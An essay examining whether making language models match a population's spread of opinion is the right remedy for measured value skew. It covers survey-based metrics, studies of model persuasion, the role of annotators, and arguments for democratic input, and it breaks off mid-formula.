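# Whether demographic representativeness is the right remedy for value skew in AI

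## What value skew is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on which people disagree. A user may ask whether abortion can be right, how strictly a country should control guns, or whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Researchers ask the models such questions, using the wording of opinion surveys, and compare the models' answers with those of the people who took the surveys. The models' answers are closer to those of some groups than to those of others.

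*Value skew* is a measured difference between the opinions or moral judgments a model expresses and those of a stated group of people, called the *reference population*. The reference population may be all adults in the United States, the inhabitants of Mongolia, or Americans over 65, and a model can be close to one of these and far from another. An *opinion distribution* is the share of a population, or of a model's answers, for each possible answer to a question, such as 60 percent yes and 40 percent no. *Representativeness* is how close a model's opinion distribution is to that of a reference population.

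In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) refer to a model's "opinions" for brevity. In their view, a model has no opinions of its own and reflects those of the people who took part in making it.

An obvious remedy for value skew is to make the model more representative. Critics reply that a model that faithfully copied a population would also copy its prejudices. Others would rather keep models out of contested questions, or let each user decide. Measurements of skew capture less than their names suggest, so we need to know what they measure before we can judge between these proposals.

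### How a model comes to express opinions

A developer first trains a model to predict text. The training program runs through an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word (a *token*), that comes next. The result is a *base model*. A base model acquires a slant on gun control even if nobody intends it to, because its continuations resemble the passages about gun control in its training text. The people who wrote those passages, mostly online, are not a representative sample of the public, and the prolific ones have more influence on the model.

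A base model does little more than continue text, so developers tune it further into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Annotators*, people the developer pays to rate or compare model outputs, mark the better of several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model toward outputs that the second model rates highly. If most annotators prefer a cautious and secular answer to a devout one, the tuned model will give more cautious and secular answers, even to questions that no annotator saw. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this procedure fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise.

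The developer also picks the annotators and writes their instructions, so its own judgments affect the result too. A survey score alone does not show which stage produced a skew, though comparing a base model with a tuned one gives a clue.

### The remedies

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the made-up question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents might want broad expansion, 30 percent expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent no change to the present access for cars. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a model can be "pluralistic", that is, can do justice to people who disagree, and each gives a different answer to the question.

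*Distribution matching*, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, makes a model express each opinion in proportion to its share of the reference population. Over many conversations, the model would favour broad expansion half of the time and the present arrangement one time in five. *Overton pluralism* presents the range of reasonable answers in one response, so every user would read about all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. *Steerable pluralism* lets a user, a community or a deployer (the organisation that builds a product on the model) set the perspective from which the model answers. A user who asks for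 priority to people with limited mobility would get an answer based on that priority.

Other remedies lie outside this scheme. *Majority matching* makes a model always give the answer that most of the reference population, or most raters, prefer. In the example city, that answer is broad expansion. *Neutrality* means favouring no side of a contested question, either by balance, which gives each side equal room, or by *abstention*, in which the model declines to give an opinion of its own. *Moral correction* adjusts a model toward the answers that its developer, or whoever else is in charge, believes to be morally right, regardless of how many people hold them. A *floor*, which can accompany any of these remedies, is a set of requirements that a model must meet whatever the opinions of the people it serves, such as producing no hate speech.

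Only distribution matching aims at representativeness in the sense defined above. Majority matching works against it, though it sounds democratic, because it removes every minority view from the model's answers. The arithmetic of the standard measure shows this.

### OpinionQA and its formula

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey panel in the United States. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships. Thousands of people answered each poll and also gave their age, income, religion, politics and other details, so the researchers could compute opinion distributions for 60 demographic groups and for the whole public.

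1. For each question, add up the human answers, with Pew's weights to correct for people whom the sample over- or under-counts. This gives the opinion distribution of the public, and the same sum within a group gives the distribution of that group.
2. Put the question to the model as a multiple-choice item, with lettered options and no further context. Read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token, ignore all other tokens, and rescale so that the probabilities of the substantive answers sum to one. These are the model's opinion distribution. The option to refuse goes into a separate comparison.
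3. Number the answers in order (1 for "a great deal", 2 for "a fair amount", and so on) and compute the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions. This is the least amount of work that turns one into the other, if moving a share of answers costs the size of the share times the number of steps it moves.
4. Divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is the number of answers minus one, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions.

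In symbols, for a set of questions Q, two opinion distributions D₁ and D₂, and N possible answers to a question:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey answers have an order. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but many common distance measures would rate the two models the same.

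Suppose now that a question has four ordered answers and that the population divides 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among them. A model divides the other way round: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The quickest way to get the distance is to compare running totals. After the first answer the population stands at 0.4 and the model at 0.1, a gap of 0.3; after the second the totals are 0.7 and 0.3, a gap of 0.4; after the third they are 0.9 and 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The gaps sum to 1.0. With four answers the divisor is 3, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The same sum for some other imaginary models gives this:

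| The model's answers | Shares | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the population | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the most popular answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| The population reversed | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the least popular answer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

No model can score below 0.33 on this question, so 0.67 is a much poorer result than it sounds. The model that always sides with the largest group gets the same score as the model that reverses the population's distribution of answers, although most people would say the first reflects the population better. The model that spreads its answers evenly, as a random generator would, reflects no one's views but scores higher than both, at 0.83.

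### The 2023 results

Santurkar and colleagues applied the measure to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. None of the models is a current product, so the figures are dated, but they set the pattern for later work. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change.

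The base models came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to other groups. The most recent tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored highest with liberals, at 0.721, compared with 0.711 for the very liberal, 0.705 for moderates, 0.683 for conservatives and 0.661 for the very conservative. It also scored higher with people who earned $100,000 or more a year (0.708) than with those who earned less than $30,000 (0.692). The base model ada showed the opposite order, scoring 0.807 with the higher earners and 0.833 with the lower earners.

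RLHF is the obvious possible cause of the skew. OpenAI had published the demographics of the annotators for InstructGPT, an earlier tuned model. They were mostly young people with college degrees, and hardly any were over 65. People over 65 were also among the groups that all nine models matched badly, along with the widowed and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues did not treat this resemblance between the annotators and the models' answers as proof, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data and annotators behind its production systems.

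Although text-davinci-003 leaned toward liberals, it was further from their views than the base model ada was, and the same was true for every other ideological group. This matters as much as the lean when choosing a remedy. Ada scored 0.811 with very conservative respondents and 0.798 with liberals. Part of its advantage may be that a model that spreads its answers does tolerably well with everyone. The rest is explained by text-davinci-003 typically putting more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. For example, its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99 percent, which is higher than his approval among Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the model had collapsed onto the most common view of some group. They sharpened each group's opinion distribution until its most popular answer dominated, and found that text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals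 and moderates.

A tuned model can therefore misrepresent a population by both leaning toward one side and reducing a range of views to one. If a developer corrected only the lean, the model would give a centrist answer with 99 percent confidence and still represent the public poorly.

The average over 1,498 questions also hides differences between topics. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave liberal answers overall, but their answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. It is also unclear how well multiple-choice results predict what a model says in conversation, where it writes paragraphs and seldom has to choose among fixed options. Santurkar and colleagues left that question open.

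### Newer models and the World Values Survey

OpinionQA covers one country. Most researchers use the World Values Survey for comparisons across the world. It began in 1981 and asks people about religion, family, politics, work and morality. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the survey's seventh wave reached 153,716 respondents in 80 countries, mostly through face-to-face interviews.

In June 2026 The Economist put this survey's questions to 25 leading models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. It plotted the results on the cultural map that political scientists draw from the survey. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the standard version of the map is made. The map is based on ten items: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, readiness to sign petitions, the importance of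 God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialist values and an index of personal autonomy. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, condenses each person's answers into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which give more weight to tolerance and civil rights. Each country is placed at the average of its people's scores.

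According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map. Two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were beyond Sweden, the country furthest in that direction. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that, on the other axis, DeepSeek was the most secular model, and both it and OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The Economist asked its questions in English. The developer's country seems to have mattered little, since Chinese, American and French models clustered in the same region.

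The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than those of the other models, but still less traditional than the averages for Latin American and African countries, which none of the 25 models resembled. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, took Talkie as proof that changing the training text can change a model's answers considerably. That is plausible and fits the earlier account of base models, but Talkie is a single case and may differ from the other 24 models in more than its training text.

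A country's position on the map is an average of people whose views vary widely. Plenty of Swedes are presumably more secular and more permissive than the Swedish average, and some of them more so than any chatbot. Models that lie "beyond Sweden" therefore differ from the typical respondent of every country, but human populations may still contain their views. The map also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary, so a model that gives the same answer every time can share a position with one that gives varied answers.

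The choice of reference population also affects the size of the measured skew and sometimes its direction. For models that lie beyond Sweden on the map, only the size changes. But a model that lies between Sweden and Italy, which is near the middle of the map, leans toward self-expression compared with Italians and away from it compared with Swedes.

Other work from 2026 uses the same survey for related questions, and the results are easy to confuse. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming one of 13 countries in the prompt moves a model's answers toward that country's distribution, using 101 questions and four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) examines how models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 represent the values of 40 countries, including how those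 values have shifted over the years. A model could do well on both and still give Swedish-looking answers when the prompt names no country. Because values shift, the survey's date also matters. Interviews for its latest wave began in 2017, so a comparison with a 2026 model uses opinions that are several years old, and some of the measured skew may only reflect changes in opinion since then.

### How the score misleads

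*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used the OpinionQA formula to rank 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how closely their answers matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. The United States ranked first and Mongolia second, ahead of the remaining English-speaking countries, even though OLMo's training data contain virtually no Mongolian text.

The explanation is the evenly spread model from the worked example. Mongolians divide almost equally among the possible answers to many of the survey's questions, so any model whose answers are spread out will seem to agree with them. Liu and colleagues computed what a uniform distribution, with the same share for every answer, would score. Subtracting that from OLMo's result shows how little is left:

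| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's score | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Score of a uniform distribution | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

OLMo's scores with Mongolia and the United States are almost equal. Yet it beats a baseline that spreads answers evenly across the options by 0.092 for the United States and only 0.025 for Mongolia, barely more than for Myanmar, which is near the bottom of the ranking. Mongolia ranks second with OLMo but between 8th and 26th with the other five models in the study. The underlying fault is more general, because it comes from the formula and the distribution of Mongolian opinion. It will inflate the score of any model that spreads its answers nearly evenly when the reference population is divided.

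OLMo's flat answers in the Mongolian result come from lists of percentages that Liu and colleagues had each model write out. Liu and colleagues also read the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Those probabilities govern what a model actually outputs. The two methods gave very different results. When the prompt named no country, the most likely answer was the same under both for only 56 to 68 percent of questions, depending on the model. The letter probabilities were far more concentrated than human opinion, and the written percentages were somewhat more even than human opinion.

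For the written percentages, the models were prompted to give an estimate "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so the result is closer to a guess about public opinion than to the model's own opinion. That guess can be excellent even if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked the question directly. Liu and colleagues therefore call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behaviour. When they mixed the two in a way that kept the most likely answer in line with behaviour, Mongolia fell in the rankings of all six models, by about 11 places on average, and from second to tenth under OLMo. The mixed scores tracked a test of everyday cultural knowledge better than scores from the written percentages did in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the test covered only 11 of the countries and did not include Mongolia.

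A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that answers on behalf of each group reverses these figures, choosing A 20 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half of the time, so the match is exact even though the model is wrong about both groups. The case is hypothetical, as Wu and Bodhwani say, but it shows why a single national figure is not enough to judge how well a model represents any group within the nation.

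### Difference and error

Researchers can fix these measurement faults by giving the score a baseline, reading the model's actual behaviour, and checking the subgroups. They would then know how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from that of a certain population. To call that difference an error, they must also assume that the model *ought* to answer as that population does.

A market researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents wants the answers those respondents would give, so any departure from them is an error. Sorensen and colleagues give this kind of simulation as the main application of distribution matching. But there is no such standard for how an assistant that gives advice or explains a controversy should answer survey questions, and nobody has settled whether its answers should resemble those of its users, other people in their country, or anyone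 at all.

Writers on value skew often go from measuring a divergence to treating it as a problem without justifying that step. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, written for Springer Nature Communities by the developer of a benchmark that compares AI responses with human values around the world, presents the divergence itself as something that should concern societies. Perhaps it should, but measuring the divergence is not enough to establish that.

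Santurkar and colleagues, who devised the score, were more cautious about it than many who have used it since. They pointed out that a closer match may be undesirable, as when the group holds racist views, or impossible, since no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They offered OpinionQA as a way to find out whose views a model reflects, and asked developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately.

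The World Values Survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose a model rejects this idea more firmly than the average respondent in every country. Its skew on that item is then large against any reference population, but a reader who believes in equal rights at work will see nothing in the answer that needs correcting.

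## What representativeness is meant to achieve

Whether a skewed answer needs correcting depends on whom it harms or wrongs. Critics of value skew have three complaints: slanted models change their users' opinions, neglect some groups of people, and let a few developers decide what millions of people hear. Making a model more representative does not address all three equally well.

### Influence on users' opinions

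Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether a slanted model influences the people who talk to it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and made liberal, conservative and neutral versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding hidden instructions to each message. Each participant talked with one version and did not know that it might be slanted.

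In one task, participants rated their support for obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. On policies conservatives tend to favour, Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved toward support, compared with Democrats who talked with the neutral one. The regression coefficient was 0.98, so the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high. Republicans who talked with the liberal model moved the other way (−0.79). On policies liberals tend to favour, the conservative model reduced support in both parties. The liberal model had no more effect on those policies than the neutral one, which had also moved people in a liberal direction.

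In the other task each participant played a mayor dividing money among four services, showed the plan to the model, discussed it and then revised it. The largest changes came from people whose model opposed their party:

| Change in budget share, in percentage points (95% interval) | Democrats with conservative model | Republicans with liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
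| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Only 54 percent of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant. Noticing it made no detectable difference to how much their views shifted, though the sample was small for that comparison.

Slanted writing tools have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side, and it changed both what they wrote and what they said in a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and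 voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, but part of such a shift in opinion may last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults, reports that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

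In these experiments, however, the researchers had set the models up to take a side or to persuade. The evidence conflicts on the slant that models show without such instructions. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied 935 registered US voters, most of whom discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but the study could not establish which feature of the conversations was responsible. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, also found shifts without explicit instructions to persuade, and their size and direction depended on the stance in each condition.

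*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a preregistered experiment. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position, but the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. Without that instruction they detected no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Both results may be right, because the other experiment measured preference between two famous candidates and this one measured positions on a policy. There is currently good evidence that deliberately slanted models cause harm, but not that ordinary skew does.

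Changing someone's mind is not always a harm, either. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six current models. Most discussed policy, while a control group discussed travel. The study compared the changes in their views on 65 policy proposals with those from earlier *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens gives its views, studies balanced briefing material, questions competing experts, discusses the matter in small groups and then gives its views again. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy with a model said that it had changed their views, and the average shifts tended to go the same way as in the deliberative polls. Few would call it manipulation if people change their views because they have learned something. Less reassuringly, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Republicans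 and Democrats, but the conversations with models did not.

Suppose nonetheless that a model's output does influence users' opinions. Distribution matching would then keep the balance of public opinion stable. Say 60 percent of people support a policy and the model's output favours it in 60 percent of conversations. Opponents would then see arguments for the policy in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of all conversations, and supporters would see arguments against it in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent. If both groups are equally persuadable, the conversions cancel out. A model that always favoured the policy would convert only opponents. Representativeness therefore protects public opinion as a whole from being shifted in one direction, but individual users are as exposed to the model's influence as before. A model that influenced nobody would also keep the balance stable.

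### Neglected groups and powerful developers

The practical objection to neglecting some groups is that a model may serve people worse if it doesn't share their outlook. These could include the elderly and the devout, whose views the models in OpinionQA matched badly. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto adds a moral objection in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). He argues that an unrepresentative pool of annotators can wrong a group, as its absence from politics or art can, even if the model's answers get no worse.

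Proportional representation does little for a small group. If 2 percent of the population holds a distinctive view, a model matched to the population will express it in one conversation out of fifty. Coyne therefore distinguishes a *representative* pool, which mirrors the population, from a *diverse* one, which contains a wide range of people, however few of each kind there are. Someone who worries that a model will overlook harms to a minority has more reason to ask for a diverse pool than a representative one.

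The complaint about developers is that they decide which values a model has. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT says that "we are aligning to our preferences", and Coyne quotes the passage as an unusually clear statement of what annotation was for. Measures of representativeness cannot detect this problem. A developer could decide alone to match public opinion, get a perfect score, and still be free to change its mind with the next release. An assembly of citizens could also instruct a developer to build a model whose answers differ from the public's, and that model would score lower even though citizens had decided how it should answer.

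### What annotators contribute

Coyne's paper is about the people who rate outputs for RLHF. Developers seldom explain why they should defer to those ratings, and he distinguishes three possible reasons. On the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to look at. On the *evidence* model, they tell the designers something the designers do not know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. On the *authority* model, they have a right to settle the question because they represent the public, and their decision binds the designers even if the designers think it mistaken. The choice affects every stage of the work:

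| Role of annotators | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own labels or among annotators | A single verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Usually a single verdict |
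| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is no test | The percentage giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Agreement is no test | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

On the extension model, it doesn't matter whether the annotator pool is representative. OpenAI tended to reject applicants for the InstructGPT work who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time, which makes sense if the annotators' job was to stand in for the researchers. Those annotators' youth and college degrees, which looked like a possible source of skew in OpinionQA, are not a defect on this view. Coyne would expect such a pool to resemble the people who design AI.

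On factual questions, competence matters more than demographic proportions. A nationally representative sample would be a poor panel for judging drug doses. Diversity can still help, since people exposed to a harm may recognise it when others do not, but there is no reason for their number to match their share of the population.

Representativeness becomes important when the designers want to know what a community thinks. It is the standard way to find out but not strictly necessary, because a few people with an unusually good sense of public opinion could in principle tell them. Only the authority model requires it. According to Coyne, a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, and a group gains some only by being a randomly chosen or representative "mini-legislature". The designers must also agree to be bound by it.

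A developer can't have this authority and also keep control. If it recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops the people who disagree with its staff, the remaining pool no longer represents the public. Coyne warns that a company could appear to hand over responsibility for its model this way while still making most of the decisions itself. He would choose among the three roles separately for each kind of judgment.

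The same distinctions apply when a developer matches its model to a survey instead of using annotators. Survey responses can provide evidence of what the public thinks. To conclude that an assistant ought to repeat those views, the developer must show either that they are likely to be right or that the public is entitled to decide.

### The argument from better answers

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines both of these arguments. It compares democratic approaches, in which the people affected determine the norms an AI follows, with "epistocratic" ones, which rely on moral theories or on experts in ethics. Both approaches start from the difficulty that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, so no developer can justify its choice of norms simply by proving them correct.

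One argument for popular input is that people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that experts have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that members of those groups would correct these biases if asked. But defenders of the argument must show that the bias is real and that a popular process would avoid it, and also answer cases where people seem to vote against their own interests.

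The other argument relies on *Condorcet's jury theorem*. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it.

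| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The argument therefore depends on whether ordinary people are more often right than wrong on the question, and on moral questions nobody can check this without already knowing the answers. It also depends on voters forming their opinions independently. If all 101 voters take their opinion from the same television channel, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Some versions of the theorem have weaker assumptions, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that somebody would have to show that those assumptions hold for the AI system in question.

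They also object that advocates of expert rule can use the same theorem. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 101 laypeople. Their second objection is that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, but part of the reason for consulting the public was uncertainty about whether moral questions have correct answers.

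Even if the theorem applies, it gives little support to representativeness. The formula does not include the demographic make-up of the voters, which would matter only if members of a mixed group were less likely to make the same mistakes. The theorem does not favour distribution matching either, because the gain in accuracy comes entirely from taking the majority's answer and discarding the rest. If 60 percent of the public is right, a model that gives each opinion in proportion to its support will be right 60 percent of the time, no better than a single voter chosen at random.

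### The argument from coercion

People may be entitled to a say even if their judgment is no better than anyone else's. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this idea is that norms imposed through an AI can coerce its users, and that a say in choosing the norms makes the coercion legitimate. Defenders of the argument have to establish four things for it to favour popular input over experts.

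The argument holds only if a model's norms can coerce people. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its user is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket, as long as another assistant or shop is easily available. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the refusal is a real restriction. A user who switches provider may not find different values, because 24 of the 25 models in the World Values Survey comparison fell in the same half of the cultural map. However, a chatbot that expresses a liberal view of abortion doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. The argument therefore applies to refusals and to systems that act for their users, but hardly at all to the survey answers researchers use to measure skew.

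The coercion must also be unjustified. Coercion normally needs a justification, and a developer that cannot prove its norms correct seems to lack one. But someone who is deeply uncertain about morality has to explain why they are so sure that coercion is wrong. Decision rules for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by its credibility and choosing the option with the best total, might also justify some norms without a vote.

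A democratic procedure must also be able to supply the missing justification. That justification risks being circular, because any procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should count equally, which someone may reasonably reject before the first vote. If the procedure is restricted to what everyone can accept, its results may be too general to govern a model, and whoever fills in the details is again imposing values on others.

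Finally, experts must be unable to solve the problem another way. But they may well be able to solve it if regulators prevent monopolies and keep differently aligned systems available. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither a purely popular nor a purely expert approach is likely to be enough.

### Whether a survey sample has authority

An argument for popular input, even a successful one, would not automatically apply to surveys. Coyne concedes that a representative pool of annotators can claim authority only because its members were selected randomly and representatively. No one elected them, and only the designers consented to their decisions. He draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lot, and finds the authority of a representative group easier to accept than that of one random individual.

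Survey respondents have a weaker claim than Coyne's annotators. An annotator at least knows that the ratings will shape a system, and can consider what the system should do. Someone who tells the World Values Survey that men have more right to scarce jobs is reporting a personal opinion, and may not want a chatbot to promote it or to voice it in proportion to its popularity. Jurors are also chosen at random, but unlike survey respondents, they know what they are deciding, hear evidence and work under a law that gives their verdict its force.

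Deliberative polls come closer, because participants learn about the issue and listen to people who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that participants gain knowledge and often change their minds, so a poll taken before deliberation can differ from what the same people would decide after it. Participants can also consider the right question, as they did in a 2023 deliberative poll for Meta, where 393 Americans considered how chatbots should behave, including whether they should draw on national perspectives that conflict with human rights. Experts still choose the briefing material, so the process involves some outside judgment, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that its appeal depends on Western liberal ideas of legitimacy.

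People seem to value procedures apart from their results. In 2022, researchers surveyed about 1,000 US citizens, recruited online, on how society should settle moral disagreements. The respondents were far apart on the moral questions themselves. For example, about 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs within ten years.

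The researchers then asked whether good social policy comes from a representative body, world-class experts, maximising happiness, broad consent, the agreement of friends and family, long thought, or a debate between well-meaning experts who disagree. On average, respondents approved of all seven methods. They favoured the representative body most, and were closer to neutral on world-class experts. The researchers also asked them to imagine a future society of highly intelligent, educated and well-intentioned people in which each method had led to the rejection of the respondent's own view of abortion. Approval fell, but stayed positive on balance for every method except the agreement of friends and family.

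This is mild evidence that people would accept a fair procedure whose outcome they dislike. The sample was not nationally representative, people tend to agree with survey statements, and most respondents expected each method to lead toward their own opinions. None of the questions mentioned AI. Approving of an imaginary procedure is also different from consenting to a real one, and none of the seven methods copied the present spread of opinion.

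## Matching the distribution of opinion in a population

Distribution matching would copy a population's present spread of opinion into a model. A developer has to choose the population, find out how its opinions divide, change the model, and check whether the model's answers divide the same way. Surveys can supply the figures for any population, but they are no basis for choosing the population.

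### Choosing the reference population

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 25 countries, where the medians were 34 percent more concerned, 42 percent equally both and 16 percent more excited. A model matched to American adults would therefore express more concern than excitement in most conversations about AI, while one matched to the international medians would most often express equal concern and excitement.

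Those medians give Greece the same influence as Brazil, which has about twenty times as many people, and they add up to only 92 percent, so they do not represent world opinion. A developer who wanted a world distribution would have to weight each country by its population and find data for the countries the survey left out.

Matching the model to its users would give yet another target. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and that use was most common among adults under 50. In Pew's 25-country survey, older people and those who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Users are therefore probably less worried than the nation as a whole. If 42 percent of users and 62 percent of non-users were mainly concerned, for example, the national figure would still be 52 percent. Some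 people may also avoid chatbots because AI worries them, in which case a model matched to its users would leave out many critics of AI.

The developer might instead choose the people an issue affects. For AI in daily life, that group includes people who never open a chatbot, since an employer or a hospital can still use AI on them. It also includes children, whom surveys of adults do not reach. For questions about debt or the climate, many of the people affected are not yet born.

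Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open. Researchers need at least to say which population they have chosen. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found that 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real population, country or subgroup to test it against, though some of the others had related aims.

Raw survey answers seldom match the distribution of opinion in the population a developer has chosen, because some people are easier to reach than others. Pollsters correct for this with weights. Suppose half of all adults are under 50, but only 40 percent of respondents are. Each younger respondent then counts as 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 people and each older one as 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If 40 percent of the younger respondents and 60 percent of the older ones are mainly concerned about AI, the overall share is 52 percent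 before weighting and 50 percent after.

For groups that do not overlap, Wu and Bodhwani write the general rule as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

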